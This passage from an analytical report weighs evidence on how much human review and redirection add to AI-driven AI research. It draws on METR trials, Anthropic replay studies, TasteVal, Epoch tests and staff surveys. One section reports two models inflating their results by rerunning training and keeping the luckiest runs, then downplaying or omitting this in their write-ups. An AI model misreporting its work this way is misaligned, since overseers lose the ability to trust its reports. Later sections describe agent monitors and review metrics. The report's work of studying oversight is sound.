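Both designs can fail if people decide which work to include. METR ran into this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In the experiment it began in August 2025, developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Fifty-seven developers contributed more than 800 tasks.

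In a February update, METR (2026) reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Other developers refused to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. It concluded that the experiment's estimate was unreliable and probably understated how much AI helped.

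Suppose 100 tasks take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If developers withhold half of the second group from the study, the measured saving falls to 20%, and if they withhold all of it, to 10%. Assigning the remaining tasks at random doesn't correct this, because the withheld tasks never enter the comparison.

In a holdout for code review, engineers may keep the changes they are worried about out of the trial to make sure a colleague reads them. This is sensible, but the trial would then include mainly changes where review adds little, and its estimate of review's effect would be too low for the lab's work as a whole. An engineer in a hurry might label a risky change as low-risk, hoping to skip the review queue. Others may ask a colleague for an informal look after the software has assigned a change to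 automated checks alone, which would make the two groups more alike.

METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. The last option would stop developers from picking tasks, but it might discourage even more of them from joining and would make differences harder to detect.

A lab has an advantage over METR because its participants are employees and their changes already pass through its own software. It can set eligibility rules and apply them automatically before anyone knows which changes will get human review. Engineers should still be able to withdraw a change that worries them, but the lab should record each withdrawal and have experts check those changes too. If the withdrawn changes contain many more defects than the rest, engineers are adding value by recognizing which changes need a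 human reader, which the holdout alone would not have measured.

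## Who chooses the better next step in research

Suppose the researcher has corrected the plan for the duplicates experiment so that both models will train for the same number of steps. The plan now has no errors, but the experiment may still not be worth running. The lab may be about to switch to a dataset without duplicates, or the result might not change what anyone does. A colleague who points this out saves two training runs without finding an error in the plan.

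Planted-error tests can't measure the value of this kind of redirection, because that depends on what each option would have led to, and a lab normally carries out only one. Logs of corrections and takeovers record how often people change the direction of the work, but not whether the new direction was better.

### Replaying a past decision

A lab can judge some of these choices by replaying them. It takes a finished project, picks a moment when the researcher had to decide what to do next, and gives an AI the same information she had then and nothing later. The AI proposes a next step. A judge who knows how the project turned out then decides whether the AI's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

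In the duplicates experiment, the researcher might have seen that the cleaned data produced a worse model and spent three days checking whether the filter had deleted useful documents. She noticed only afterwards that one model had trained for longer. A replay would stop just before those three days. If the AI proposed comparing the number of training steps, the judge would know that this check would find the problem.

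Anthropic ran a study of this kind on sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course before it recovered. Several Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It chose the proposal over the researcher's step 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026.

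With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The two models were apparently tested on the same moments, which makes the comparison between them more precise. If they had been tested on separate sets, the 13-point rise would be only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

### Why 64% doesn't mean that the AI chooses better

Anthropic warns that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. This selection can have a very large effect. In the invented example below, a person and an AI are equally good at choosing, and each independently makes a bad choice in 20% of decisions.

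| Per 1,000 decisions | AI chooses well | AI chooses badly |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses well | 640 | 160 |
| Person chooses badly | 160 | 40 |

If a lab replayed only the 200 decisions at which the person chose badly, the AI would do better in 160 of them, or 80%. The person would likewise do better in 80% of the AI's 200 bad choices if the lab replayed only those. So an AI that is worse than the researchers overall could still score 64% on human detours. That score doesn't prove the AI is worse, though, because researchers probably go wrong mostly on hard decisions, where an AI is also more likely to go wrong.

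Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Combining the two results gives a rough estimate for all decisions. If a tenth of them were detours and the rest were strong moves, the judge would prefer the AI's suggestion in about 24% of cases (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). The judge would prefer it more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researchers' decisions were detours.

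This estimate leaves out decisions that were neither detours nor especially strong, and the 20% covers the tested models in general, not just Mythos Preview. But it suggests that Anthropic's researchers were still choosing the better next step most of the time in early 2026. They had Claude's help, and some of the detours may have begun with a suggestion from Claude.

Hindsight makes both results less reliable. The hours wasted on a detour are on record, but nobody tried the AI's alternative, which might have wasted just as many. For the strong moves, hindsight favors the researcher, whose choice is known to have succeeded while the AI's suggestion was never tried. The 64% is therefore probably too high and the 20% too low. Hindsight can also make sensible gambles look like mistakes. An experiment with a one in three chance of solving the problem in an hour may have been the right thing to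 try even though it failed.

The judge was also a Claude model, and it may prefer reasoning that resembles its own. Anthropic ran the test with strong human moves partly to check for this, and the judge preferred the researcher four times out of five, so it does not always side with Claude. A smaller bias could still decide close cases. Mythos Preview won about 83 of the 129 comparisons, and if 18 of those should have gone to the researcher, the score would be about even. The bias matters less for the rise from 51% to 64%, because the judge would have favored both models, unless the newer one was better at making a weak plan sound convincing.

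A lab could avoid the selection problem by sampling from all decisions. It would first need a rule for what counts as a decision, such as every point at which a researcher approved a plan or gave the agent a new instruction. Software would then draw decisions at random, before anyone looked at their outcomes. A sample of 400 would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. Choosing the color of a chart shouldn't count as much as committing a month of computing, so the lab should separately report decisions that commit substantial resources.

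The judges should include people who didn't work on the project. Someone should rewrite both proposals at the same length and in the same style so that the judges can't tell which one came from the AI. The judges should also be able to call a tie. They could rate each pair twice, once before they learn what happened and once afterward. The size of the difference between the two ratings would show how much hindsight affects them. The projects also have to be recent enough that the AI did not learn their results in training.

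### Letting the experiments decide

A test needs no judge if both sides' proposals lead to real experiments with a score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight open-ended tasks from several areas of AI research, including choosing training data and making models resist manipulative prompts. The person or model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code for everyone, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison much.

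Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip for training AI models, and could last up to 120 hours in total. After each scored experiment, the participant saw a score on one dataset, but the final result depended on a hidden one. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid the experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours first, but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models.

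A model's score is the computing time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the computing time the model needed to match it. If the expert needed all 40 hours and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which corresponds to matching the expert after about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were few tasks and the ratios often differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, including salary.

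Compared with the replay study, this is much better evidence that an AI can choose good next steps. The model's choices had real consequences, and it had to beat the best expert attempt at each task rather than a researcher who had just made a wrong choice. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so such comparisons quickly go out of date.

The experts did have one clear advantage. In their strongest attempts, they first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of a training run). A reviewer who asks whether an improvement is more than noise could therefore keep an agent from building on one that isn't real.

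*TasteVal* can't show how much such a reviewer would add, because nobody tested experts and Opus 5.5 together. As with the centaurs, a reviewer who does worse than the model alone might still improve its work, or might slow it down with bad suggestions.

Some of the models' efficiency may also depend on having a score to aim at. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and told models only that one existed. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. But researchers at a lab usually have to work out for themselves what counts as progress, so the version without a visible score is closer to their work.

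The test also provides little evidence about original ideas. A model sorted 540 of the AI submissions by novelty and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. Most of the experts' work combined known methods, which may be enough to do well in 40 hours.

### Research without a score

Research groups also need work that has no automatic score, such as planning a project or writing up results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Epoch's graders gave Fable 5.2 an average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss which findings mattered most. They also rated their own output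 above better human work, which is another reason not to let a model judge replays by itself.

An earlier round, which covered 11 tasks according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), gives an example of what a person can still add. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the agent then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Anyone who asked why so many answers were missing would have sent it back to change one setting. As in the duplicates experiment, the agent mistook a flaw in its own setup for a fact about the world.

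Epoch's graders know the house style, while the models have to infer it from examples, so some of the lost points reflect presentation more than judgment. The standard is also strict, because work that meets 82% of the requirements still fails. But someone at Epoch would have to find and fix the other 18% before using the work.

Differences in feedback probably explain the contrast with *TasteVal* better than differences between the models do. An agent that gets a score after each experiment can see that its last idea failed and that it should try another. On *TasteVal*, 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts were still improving after 30 of the 40 hours, compared with 21% of attempts by the older GPT-5. On Epoch's tasks, the newer models had no sign that their first attempt wasn't good enough. If this explanation is right, human redirection should matter most in projects that don't yet have a good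 measure of progress.

A score doesn't remove the need for a critical reader, though. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of refining a language model after its main training. The test compared their results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved at most 15% of that technique's improvement once the comparison allowed for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

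Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the luckiest. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. A researcher who trusted the reports would have continued in an unproductive direction.

This test covered a single problem, and newer models have since replaced both. When Owen and Bye tried some of the newer models, those models had apparently memorized the paper, so the test could no longer show whether they would have had the idea. They still didn't match the original result, which suggests that carrying out the idea was part of the difficulty and that a better direction from a person would not have been enough.

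### When people set the goal

In Anthropic's April 2026 project, agents designed every experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80% on some test, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the gap. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%.

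The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, while two people working for a week would put in around 80 hours. A fairer comparison would give both sides the same dollar budget or report each side's progress after every $1,000 spent. Even so, the difference in results is so large that people probably added little to the choice of experiments once the goal and the score were fixed.

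But the experiment had no version in which agents also chose the problem and the scoring, so it doesn't show how much those human choices were worth. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so somebody also had to recognize that closing the gap had not quite solved the problem and decide what to try next.

Public contests show what kinds of ideas people and agents contribute when everyone has the same goal. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100s. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the contest's 77 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half. METR (2026) sorted these records by how deep each idea was, from changing a setting to original research that others later adopted, and by whether the contributor had imported, adapted or invented it.

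Only four records credited an AI agent, always together with a person. All four were shallow or moderate ideas that the agents had imported or adapted rather than invented. Four records are too few to tell whether invention was still up to people. A third of the records since January 2025 were inventions, so four drawn at random would include none about one time in five. Shallow and moderate ideas also produced most of the total speedup. One agent found that one of the program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

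We also don't know how much the people behind those four agents directed them, or how many failed attempts those people discarded. A person who reads fifty proposals and submits the only good one has made a valuable choice, but the contest records only the winning program.

In July, METR (2026) ran agents on the speedrun by themselves and compared their progress with what people would have achieved for the same money. It estimated from interviews with two frequent contributors that each further 1% gain in speed cost roughly $2,500 in human labor. The better agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real improvements but were more cost-effective than people only up to budgets of about $3,000. The apparent gains of two older models disappeared when METR retested their final programs.

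METR's figures are very rough, partly because they rest on so few interviews, but they fit its idea that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then run out, while people keep finding harder ones. *TasteVal* gave everyone new tasks and limited computing time, which may have favored whichever side found the easy improvements faster. A lab that replays decisions should therefore include some from late in a project, when a person's suggestions may be worth more.

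METR also describes a third comparison, with people who use agents. This is closest to how labs work, and METR says an experiment would be very informative but hard to organize. Comparing its results with those of agents alone would show how much the people add at each budget.

### Logging the plan and running both versions

A lab can make a similar comparison during its normal work. When an agent has written a plan, the software saves a copy before the researcher sees it. She approves the plan, changes it or stops the work. Unless she approves it, she records what she did and why in a sentence or two, and notes whether she was correcting an error, choosing a different method or choosing a different question. She should do this before the results are in, because it is easy to misremember the reason for a decision once it has turned out well.

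The saved plan has to contain the agent's own ideas. If the researcher writes "train both for the same number of steps" in her first message, the log will show no redirection, even though the idea was hers. Her first message usually includes the choice of problem too. For some projects, the lab could therefore give an agent the same notes and earlier results the researcher has and, before she states her goal, ask it what to study next.

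The lab then runs both versions of a random sample of the changed plans, leaving out any plan that a person rejected as unsafe. The sample has to be random because researchers would otherwise pick the changes they are proudest of. Separate agents carry out the two versions with the same computing budget and no further help, so that the plans differ only in the researcher's change. Experts who don't know which version is which read both reports and judge which one the lab learned more from. If the researcher stopped the work, the lab compares the original plan with whatever she did with the time and computing instead.

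Suppose researchers change 200 of 1,000 plans, and the lab runs both the original and the changed version of 40 of those. The changed version turns out better in 18 cases, worse in 8 and no different in 14. That is a net improvement in 10 of the 40, or about 50 per 1,000 plans if the other changed plans follow the same pattern. If the changes were as likely to hurt as to help, a split at least this uneven would still come up about 8% of the time, so the lab would need a larger sample to be confident.

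To measure the overlap between human and AI review, the lab can give its AI reviewer the saved plans without the results and have it suggest changes. If the AI reviewer suggests the same change as the human in 6 of the 18 cases where the human version was better, people were needed for only the other 12.

The log also leaves out cases where researchers should have redirected the work but didn't. A second expert could read a random sample of the plans that researchers approved unchanged and propose a different version wherever they see a better one. Running some of these alternatives as well would show how much the researchers had missed.

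Running both versions of an experiment roughly doubles its cost. The lab can test expensive plans at a smaller scale first, although Anthropic's April result suggests that small-scale findings may not carry over. Models may eventually predict some results well enough to make the second run unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked several models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the earlier results. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the minimum that randomness makes unavoidable. Predictions that inaccurate could help a lab rule out a plan that is almost certain to fail, but not reliably choose between two reasonable ones.

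## What researchers say about their own contribution

Asking a researcher whether she improved an experiment takes far less work than running two versions of it, and labs already survey their staff about AI. But people can badly misjudge how much AI changes their own work, even right after finishing it, and they may be just as bad at judging how much they change the AI's work.

### Feeling faster

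The best-known evidence of this is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 programmers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or bar AI use. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

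The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%. Afterward they thought it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks had taken 19% longer. Their first estimate was off by 43 percentage points, and working both with and without AI reduced that error by only four.

The study included so few programmers that the true slowdown from AI could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even at 2%, the programmers' own estimate of a 20% speedup would have been 22 points too favorable. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the finding that AI slows programmers down.

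The earlier slowdown did not reappear in METR's (2026) later trial, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, but the true savings were probably larger, because many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* gives a 6% speedup for the whole sample and notes that developers reported a much larger one.

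If AI did save the original programmers about 18%, their old estimate of 20% had become nearly right, but only because the tools had improved. So an accurate estimate in one year doesn't mean people have learned to estimate well.

Reviewers have a harder question to answer than these programmers, who could at least look at a clock. A reviewer has to imagine what would have happened if she had not read the change, and she never sees the defects she missed. In the planted-error experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants were confident about most of the programs in which they had left a defect.

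### Three times as fast, or twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much AI had increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

METR had expected people to give higher answers when asked about speed, because they use AI for things that would not have been worth doing by hand. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of her week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. She has done 3.9 weeks' worth of work in one week (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), but her research has hardly benefited.

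METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively thinks this is because they knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their answers closer to the truth, though they may have adjusted too far or do different work. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

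The sample may also be unusual. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so.

Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most unnecessary extra projects. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings and partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

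Even an accurate figure for output per person wouldn't show how fast the lab's research is advancing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team interviewed about 15 employees and considered staff surveys and data on model performance, computing and staffing, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, The Rundown AI reports. That rate is compatible with a fourfold increase in output, because progress also depends on computing power and some of the extra output may contribute little. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

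### Questions that push people towards an answer

In May 2026, METR criticized a survey that Anthropic had used as its main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely," defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as one who put it at 45%.

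METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also objected to the wording of the employee survey. Employees were told at the start that the survey was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a particular danger level. The heading above the most important question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months, which employees could easily take as a hint about the answer the company expected.

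Five of the 16 at first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had since become more pessimistic about the model. One of them never directly answered the question again, but Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Still, because Anthropic asked only these five to reconsider, the follow-up could only reduce the number of higher-risk answers.

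The sample was also small. Even if all 16 had said no without follow-up, and were typical of the staff, about one employee in six could still have disagreed. METR accepted that the risk from the model was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, and either adding an option for chances below 1% or letting respondents give their own percentage.

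Answers about a model's abilities also go out of date quickly. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models from July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

A lab that surveys its reviewers could make all of these mistakes. If the lowest answer to "How much did your review improve this change?" is "a little," reviewers can't report that their review did nothing. If managers follow up only with reviewers who call review pointless, some of them will probably soften their answers. Reviewers may also exaggerate their contribution because they worry about their jobs, so the lab should have someone other than their managers collect the answers.

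### Complaints from OpenAI's researchers

Interviews can reveal problems that a multiplier doesn't show. In November 2026, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's researchers criticized the research judgment of its agents and complained about "AI slop," poor work that AI produces in bulk. Yet OpenAI estimated that agents were finishing 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help, double the share in March.

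Both can be true, because researchers also give agents more work. The agents' daily running time per researcher had grown elevenfold. A hypothetical researcher who delegated 10 such tasks a week in March and 40 in October would have seen about 8 a week fail or need help in March and about 22 in October. That is nearly three times as many, although the success rate had doubled. Some slop may also count as success, if the code runs but nobody would want to maintain it.

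The interviews give some clues about where people thought they still mattered, but can't show how common bad work was or how often a researcher stopped it. Interviewees said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their advantage in ideas would last. An Anthropic employee also thought people had an advantage in seeing the bigger picture, beyond the immediate task.

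OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%, or four people on a team of ten. The trade was hypothetical, so respondents might not actually make it. Their answers indicate how much they value the agents, but not how much they value people reviewing AI-written work, because the remaining six might spend all their time choosing problems and none reviewing code.

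### Asking the opposite question

Nearly all of these questions are about what AI adds to people's work. Suppose a researcher produces 1 unit of useful work alone and 4 with an agent, and truthfully reports a fourfold gain. She adds 2.5 units if the agent would have produced 1.5 without her, and nothing if it would have produced 4, but her survey answer would be the same in both cases.

METR asked its 349 respondents how they review AI's work and what they let it do without permission, but it has not analyzed those answers. The older survey of Google engineers came closer to what a lab needs because it covered one recent change, while general questions about review mostly measure whether people approve of it. All the engineers called review valuable, but hardly any said it had found a bug in that change.

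A lab could therefore have software pick a few items that each person reviewed in the past two days and ask the same five questions about each one:

| Question | What it helps to estimate | How to check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did you change, or ask the agent to change? ("Nothing" is a valid answer.) | Catches and redirections | Compare the versions saved before and after review |
| Would a test or the AI reviewer have caught the problem anyway? | Overlap | Run those checks on the uncorrected version |
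| If it had gone through, how many hours of work would it have cost? | Severity | Have experts estimate the cost without seeing the answer |
| Could you explain this change, and why the agent made it this way, without using the AI? | Understanding | Ask some people for the explanation, and have someone who knows the code grade it |
| How likely is it, in percent, that a serious defect is still there? | Awareness of what review misses | Have experts examine a random sample |

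The items should include changes that the reviewer approved without a comment, but a random sample would contain very few catches. In the earlier example, people caught 8 defects per 1,000 changes that nothing else caught, so 150 randomly chosen reviews would include about one such catch. The lab could ask about every review that led to a correction and a small random share of the rest, then weight the answers to match the real proportions.

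The questions need small changes for research plans. For the duplicates experiment, the lab could ask the researcher what she changed in the agent's plan and whether the agent would have noticed the problem before launching the training runs. It could check the second answer by having another copy of the agent review the original plan.

### Comparing the answers with the logs

Across a whole industry, people's sense of how AI affects their work can differ from what records show. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes a 2025 survey in which most developers felt that AI had boosted their work. Data from Faros AI, which tracks software teams, showed that the same developers' review time had risen sharply. By May 2026, Faros AI's data covered 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had continued, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull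 request had all grown several times faster.

The most useful comparison for a lab is probably between how many of their catches reviewers think other checks would also have made and how many those checks actually make. Suppose reviewers report catching 40 defects and say that other checks would have caught 10 of them. The lab runs its tests and AI reviewer on the 40 uncorrected versions, and they catch 25. The reviewers thought that 30 defects would have been missed without them, but the actual number was 15.

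The lab could then use the survey, which takes less effort, between the more demanding measurements. If reviewers report 20 catches next month that only they could have made, the lab can halve that number and estimate 10. The lab would need to measure this ratio again, along with the overlap, after changing the AI reviewer.

The percentages in the last question are also easy to check. If reviewers give each of 200 changes a 5% chance of containing a serious defect, about 10 should have one. If experts find 30, the reviewers are too confident. A lab could show each team this result before its next survey, which might lower inflated answers, as the earlier trial may have done for METR's staff.

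Some logs can show that a researcher's answer is wrong but can't confirm that it is right. If a reviewer says she corrected an error in the data filter, but the filter is the same in every saved version, she is probably remembering another change. If the filter did change, the agent may have found the error first. To check who found it, the lab needs the agent's transcript and the time of each comment as well as the final code.

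The lab should also look at the logs of people who don't answer the survey. Those who approve changes within seconds may be too busy to respond, in which case the answers would come mostly from careful reviewers and make review look better than it is. If the people who skip the survey spend much less time on each line, the lab should have experts examine some of their reviews.

Asking a researcher to explain a change may itself expose a mistake. If she has to say how long each model trained in the duplicates experiment, she may realize that the comparison was unfair. The lab should correct the mistake but record that the survey found it. Otherwise it would credit ordinary review with catching a mistake that she noticed only because somebody asked.

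## Using the measurements as an early warning

If a lab plants errors and questions its reviewers just once, it learns how well review worked at that time. To find out whether review is getting worse, it has to repeat the measurements and decide beforehand which results would make it act.

### Five metrics and how hard they are to collect

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) is the fullest published scheme for using these measurements as an early warning. It proposes 14 metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and how that affects progress and oversight. Five of them directly concern human review.

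| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects by level of review | The review each sampled AI output received, its defects, their severity and when someone found them | Low to moderate | People disagree about what counts as a defect |
| People with AI against AI alone | How well each does on the same research tasks | Moderate | The gap depends on the people's skill and the choice of tasks |
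| AI use in high-stakes decisions | What AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and how people oversaw it | Low to moderate | Researchers may understate the AI's role |
| Researchers' time | The share of working time spent on reviewing AI outputs and on other activities | Moderate | Time doesn't show how hard someone is thinking |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take, and what approval each one needs | Moderate to high | Practice can differ from the written rules |

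The feasibility ratings are from Chan and colleagues. They recommend measuring AI use in high-stakes decisions as one of the easiest places to start, yet they rate it no more feasible than tracking defects, which they expect to take the most effort. The data is probably easy to collect, because a company can add a few questions to the sign-off for a large training run. Defining which decisions count as high-stakes is harder.

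A company would report how many defects there were and how long each one went unnoticed. The delay matters because a mistake takes more work to fix the later someone finds it, as in the duplicates experiment. The company also needs to label which parts of an output came from an AI, since most outputs are a mixture. Its later checks may be better at catching people's mistakes than agents' mistakes, so agents' work could look cleaner than it is.

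The comparison between people with AI and AI alone measures oversight only if the people oversee the AI. If the people and the AI work on separate parts of a task, a better joint result doesn't show that review helped. A lab should therefore decide beforehand what the people may do, such as reading a plan and asking for changes.

Permission lists are the easiest to produce because any company that uses agents has already decided what they may do. But Chan and colleagues warn that the approval behind an entry could be "perfunctory." If a lab requires a person to approve every large training run, its list will look the same even if reviewers stop reading the plans.

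Many of the 14 metrics are also lagging indicators, which record changes after they happen. By the time the numbers look bad, a lab may have fewer ways to respond. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and some might understate their automation for fear of government intervention.

### What labs publish now

No leading AI company appears to publish defect rates by level of review, or how many defects only people catch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released in September 2026, comes closest. It covers the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents and how it divides its computing power.

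The figures on oversight mostly describe automated monitoring. One system checks agents' actions before they happen, and in August it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person.

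杨 points out in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现* that the share of blocked decisions is not a rate of errors or dangerous behavior. It leaves out anything the monitor missed. The monitor also looks for dangerous actions, not research errors such as training two models for different lengths of time.

People therefore read about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. These may well be the right ones to read, but the lab can check this only by having people read some of the others. If they read 50 of the others at random and found nothing serious, up to about 6% of the rest, or 6,000 transcripts a week, could still be serious. If they read 1,000 and found nothing serious, that limit would fall to about 300 a week.

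OpenAI's tally of researchers' workweeks covers part of the metric for researchers' time. Anthropic's study of past bugs on claude.ai covers part of the defect metric, but only for AI review of one product.

### What each pattern means

A lab can learn much more from three numbers together than from any one of them: the detection rate for planted errors, the number of escaped defects per 1,000 changes, and the number of unique catches, meaning defects that people caught and no other check would have caught. In all four cases below, unique catches have fallen.

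| What has happened | Detection rate | Escaped defects | What the lab should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is better and reviewers are alert | Steady, or slightly lower | Fewer | Review fewer low-risk changes and spend the time on plans and risky work |
| Reviewers have stopped paying attention | Lower for every kind of error | As many or more | Give each reviewer less to read, and limit what agents may do on the strength of an approval |
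| Reviewers no longer understand the work | Lower mainly for errors that require knowledge of the system | More, often severe and found late | Have people do some of the work themselves, and slow down changes to the parts nobody can explain |
| Other checks now make the same catches | Steady | No more than before | Move people to problems that the other checks don't look for |

As the AI improves, the detection rate may drop a little even if reviewers are as careful as before, because errors become rarer and people find rare things harder to spot. The lab should keep planting errors after it cuts back on review. Otherwise it could mistake the next drop in errors caught for another improvement in the AI.

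Inattention and lost understanding are easy to confuse. Suppose reviewers at first catch 14 of 20 simple slips and 8 of 20 harder errors that only someone familiar with the training code would notice. If a year later they catch 7 simple slips and 4 harder errors, they are probably reading less carefully. If they catch 14 simple slips and 2 harder errors, they are reading as carefully as before but no longer know the training code well enough. The lab can confirm the cause by giving them new examples, telling them that each one contains an error and letting them take as long as they like. Inattentive reviewers should do much better, while reviewers who no longer know the code well enough will still miss most of the harder errors.

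The two problems need different remedies. Smaller changes and a lighter load should help a reviewer who is tired or bored, but extra time won't help one who has never worked with the code. That reviewer might need to spend a few weeks writing parts of it, or the lab might have to bring back a colleague who has worked with it.

When other checks catch the same defects as human reviewers, a lab should look at severe defects separately before it stops human review, since people and the AI reviewer may agree on a hundred small bugs but disagree on a severe one. It can then remove review step by step, using a holdout for low-risk changes. The freed reviewers could read research plans, where they can still ask whether an experiment would answer its question.

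Escaped defects can also rise when reviewers are as effective as before. If agents submit twice as many defects, reviewers who still find 60% of them will let twice as many through. Unique catches should then rise too. In that case, the lab needs more reviewers, fewer changes or better automated checks, and retraining its current reviewers would achieve little.

These patterns can occur together, and a lab-wide average can hide them. For example, a lab might have ten teams of equal size, each with a detection rate of 60%. If one team's rate falls to 20%, the lab's overall rate falls only to 56%.

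### How large a fall should set off an alarm

Suppose a lab plants 50 errors each quarter. Reviewers catch 30 in one quarter and 20 in the next, so the detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4.6% of the time by the usual test, just under the customary 5% threshold, and about 7% of the time by a stricter exact test.

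The detection rate has fallen by a third, but the lab can barely tell. If the true rate fell from 60% to 40%, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level only about half the time, because chance would often make the observed drop smaller than the true one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the lab would need to plant considerably more errors.

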